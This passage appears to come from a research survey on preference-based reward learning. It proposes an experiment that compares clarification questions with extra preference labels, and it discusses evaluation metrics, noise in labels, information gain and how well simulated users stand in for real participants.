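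Removal takes none of the person's time, so that group can spend the full ten minutes on new pairs. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, tested removal on labels that GPT-4o-mini gave when comparing a simulated robot's movements. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two answers conflicted. Label accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.8%, and the robot improved but still failed at its task. With people, removal could also delete useful evidence. In the summary example, it might delete the report label, the only sign that the user wants long summaries of reports.

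All five groups start with the same pairs because the choice of pairs can affect how reliably people answer. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality coefficient of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons that also asked which feature was responsible for the choice. With a reward gap of 1, people would choose the better option 83% of the time in the first case and more than 99% in the second. Giving a reason may have made people more careful, but the software had also picked different pairs for the two conditions. The options in the feature-question pairs differed in fewer features, which may have made them easier to compare.

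The experimenter should also match the groups on time spent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label one pair, so equal numbers of tasks can take very different amounts of time. Basu and colleagues matched their conditions on the number of queries. Peng and colleagues did too, and also recorded the time. The ten minutes should include time spent waiting for the model to write a question, a delay that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out for live queries. Computation is a separate resource, and the method in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) uses more of it so that people have fewer questions to answer.

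### Measuring the reward function

A few days later, everyone compares 20 new pairs without any questions or explanations. The experimenter fixes each person's reward function before this test, then checks how well it predicts their choices. This is one of three common kinds of measure:

| Measure | Available when the true reward is unknown? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out choices | Yes | Errors about behaviour that rarely appears in the test |
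| Closeness to known weights | No | Whether the errors affect behaviour |
| Quality of optimised behaviour | Yes, if people compare the behaviours | Which part of the reward is wrong |

For the second measure, researchers often use the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. It is 1 if the weights have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the third, they find the behaviour that scores highest under the learned reward and calculate how much true reward it gives up, which is called regret:

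regret = r(best behaviour under the true reward) − r(best behaviour under the learned reward)

Here r is the true reward. In simulations, Basu and colleagues used the cosine, the regret, and the probability that the software assigned to the true weights. They could not calculate any of these measures for real people, so they had participants compare the resulting driving instead.

Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants follow an assigned reward function, so they knew the true weights. However, this only tests whether people can communicate a preference they have been given, so an experiment should also include a version in which people use their own preferences.

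Test accuracy and the cosine similarity between reward weights can give conflicting results. Suppose every long summary in the test includes the figures and every short one leaves them out. A reward for length and a reward for figures then predict the same choices, although the cosine between their weights is zero. If the user only cares about the figures, the reward for length would still have perfect test accuracy, but a system optimising for it could write long summaries without the figures.

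Learned weights can also be close to the true weights and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the true weights for distance to the laptop and distance to a person are 0.995 and 0.1, and the software learns 0.995 and −0.1. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.98, but the robot will move towards the person whenever this doesn't bring it closer to the laptop.

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still produce agents that fail at the task. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, trained reward models on language models' judgements of steps in a simple game where an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The reward model trained on labels from Mixtral ranked 74% of pairs correctly, but the agents that used it failed to learn the task. With labels from Llama 3 70B, it ranked 97% correctly and the agents succeeded. Mahmud and colleagues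 had a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini. An experiment on clarification should therefore also have people compare the optimised behaviours, without knowing which group each came from.

### Mistakes in the test choices

Mistakes in held-out choices make any improvement look smaller than it is. If people choose their preferred option 80% of the time, a reward function that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will match 68% of their choices, and one that ranks 90% correctly will match 74%, so an improvement of ten percentage points will appear as only six.

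To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, each group would have to make about 890 test choices, or 20 each from 45 people. The true number is somewhat higher because choices by the same person are not independent. If people never made mistakes, about 200 choices would be enough. Having people judge every test pair twice and keeping only the consistent answers wouldn't reduce the work, since it would take about 900 judgements.

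Held-out choices may also fail to reflect a stable preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the field has no tools yet for telling which choices reflect one. With clarification, a question could also create the preference that the test then confirms. To check for this, the experimenter can leave some of the first 30 labels out of training. If clarification improves predictions of the later choices but not of these earlier ones, the questions may have changed what people want.

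### When a question is worth its time

The summary example gives a rough limit on how long a question can take. The context question provides 0.531 bits, about 2.5 times the 0.212 bits from another report label. On this measure, the question is more efficient than another label only if it takes less than about 2.5 times as long. For example, if a label takes 10 seconds, the question has to take less than about 25 seconds.

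The limit is slightly higher when the alternative is several labels, because the labels partly repeat each other. Two more report labels and one more email label together provide 0.562 bits, which is less than three times 0.212, so the question is worth about 2.8 labels. If answers are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the limit falls to 1.3 times as long as a label takes.

Bits are an imperfect stand-in for reward quality because they count information that doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose the model will summarise emails and reports equally often, and always uses the length that seems more likely to be right:

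| What the person does next | Expected information gain (bits) | Summaries with the right length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 75.0% |
| Answers the context question | 0.531 | 75.0% |
| Labels one report pair | 0.212 | 77.5% |
| Labels two report pairs and one email pair | 0.562 | 85.4% |
| Answers the context question, then a general question about length if the answer is "no" | 0.770 | 90.5% |
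| Labels three report pairs and three email pairs | 0.903 | 91.3% |

Together, the context question and the general question are as useful as between five and six labels. The person answers 1.5 questions on average, so by this measure, asking questions breaks even with labeling when each question takes about 3.7 times as long as a label. Judging the context question only by the bits of information it provides would overestimate its value when it is asked alone and underestimate its value as part of a plan.

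*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) sets the more suitable goal of matching the true reward under a chosen metric with few queries. Here the metric could be the share of summaries with the right length. Lower uncertainty is also a poor test result by itself, because uncertainty falls even when a model becomes confident in the wrong hypothesis.

### What simulated users leave out

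Researchers can run this experiment cheaply with simulated users, whose true reward they know, but the results depend on whether those users answer as people would. Tang and colleagues examined this in Ask2Decide, their benchmark of 43 planning tasks with missing facts. They ran 79 sessions with 19 people on 22 of the tasks. As noted earlier, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an uncalibrated simulated user.

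A researcher who relied on the uncalibrated simulated user would have underestimated the agent's first plans and slightly overestimated its final ones. With this user, 48.5% of first plans were unworkable, compared with 32.9% with people. After up to two revisions, 6.1% were unworkable with the simulated user and 7.6% with people.

Tang and colleagues then built a simulated user that rejects, hints and corrects about as often as their participants did. The simulated user omitted the correcting fact in 48% of replies. Across 11 measures of how it replied, it differed from people about half as much as the uncalibrated version did. The participants weren't experts in the tasks. They worked from notes and could see a check of each plan, so real experts might reply differently.

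Tests with this calibrated user produced the earlier finding that three of the four language models uncovered decisive facts only slightly more often than irrelevant ones (39–52% versus 32–41%). The fourth model hardly asked anything. On 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones. These rates might differ with real people.

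For reward feedback, the greatest risk is that the simulated user answers questions too well. Researchers often add errors to simulated labels, but if they take the answers straight from the true reward, the comparison is biased towards clarification. If 43% of answers to the context question contained nothing useful, the expected gain would fall from 0.531 to 0.303 bits, and the question would be worth asking only if it took no more than 1.4 times as long as a label. At 7%, the limit would be 2.3 times as long. The 43% comes from replies to wrong plans, not answers to questions, so the right figure for reward feedback is unknown. Researchers should vary it and report the point at which clarification is no longer worthwhile.

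Ask2Decide also has a control condition in which the agent receives every fact at the start. On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an unworkable one, GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. Most of its loss therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning. A reward experiment with assigned preferences could copy this control by giving the model a full written description of those preferences. If the resulting reward function were still poor, better questions would not fix it.

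### Checking a simulated user

High agreement with people can be misleading. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their simulated user's verdicts matched human verdicts on 72 of 89 conversations (81%). But people were satisfied with 74 of the conversations, so a program that labeled every conversation satisfactory would have matched them 83% of the time. The simulated user accepted seven of the 15 conversations that people found unsatisfactory.

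In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the checks on simulated users by deliberately introducing ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Sets of checks from three earlier studies caught only five or six. Simulated users that approved broken work even got higher combined scores than unaltered ones. All three sets also missed a simulated user that favoured one agent over others, a fault that could determine which of two ways of asking questions appears better.

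The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, though they had designed the checks in response to these gaps. They then used the checks to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. None of the six was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching people's general behaviour and preserving each person's goals. A simulated user that ranks two methods correctly may therefore still be a poor source of individual answers.

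*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites further studies in which simulated users cooperated too readily or answered more accurately than people. Either tendency would make clarification look more useful than it is. Simulations are still useful for finding faults in a method and choosing which versions to try on people, but a finding that clarification works better than collecting more labels needs to be confirmed with real users.

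### The missing comparison

Searches of arXiv found no study that added clarification dialogue when collecting preference data for a language model's reward model and compared this with collecting more labels at the same cost.

The closest work is on a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. A person judges examples of an agent's behaviour, the system discusses the reasons with them, and a language model uses the conversation as a reward function. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compare this system with a similar one that has no reflective dialogue, and with neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

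In the 2024 paper, the version without dialogue uses only what each participant said before the reflection began. The full system therefore has more input from the same person, and any advantage could come from the extra time rather than the dialogue. A fairer control would have participants spend that extra time judging more examples.

The table compares the main studies. Handa et al. and Li et al. gave people equal time with each method, but their participants had no earlier feedback to clarify. None of the studies compares asking about unclear feedback with collecting more labels for the same amount of human time.

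| Study | Real or simulated people | Request or feedback | Compared with | Reward function inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 10 people, plus simulations | Feedback: the reason for each choice | The same number of plain comparisons | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | 36 people with assigned preferences, plus simulations | Feedback: the reasons for each choice | The same number of plain comparisons | Yes |
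| Merker and colleagues, *Asking Smarter Questions* | 12 people, plus simulations | Feedback: demonstrations that neglected a feature | The same number of queries without an explanation | Yes |
| Mahmud and colleagues, MAPLE | Simulated | Feedback: choices with occasional remarks | Choices alone | Yes |
| *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* | Real | Feedback: reasons for judgements | A system without dialogue, and networks trained on labels | Yes |
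| Hyk and Saisubramanian, CLIPR | 30 people, plus simulations | Feedback: decisions the user rejected | GATE, and learning from corrections | No, written rules |
| Li and colleagues, GATE | 388 people | Neither: preferences from scratch | Written descriptions and labelled examples | No, GPT-4 predicted judgements |
| Handa and colleagues, OPEN | About 40 people per version | Neither: preferences from scratch | Questions chosen by GPT-4 | Yes |
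| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, REVOIR | Simulated, with some human checks | Request | Immediate replies and ordinary prompting | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, *Is That Clear?* | 180 people | Request | No questions | No |
| Tang and colleagues, Ask2Decide | 19 people for calibration, simulated in the main test | Request | All the facts at the start | No |
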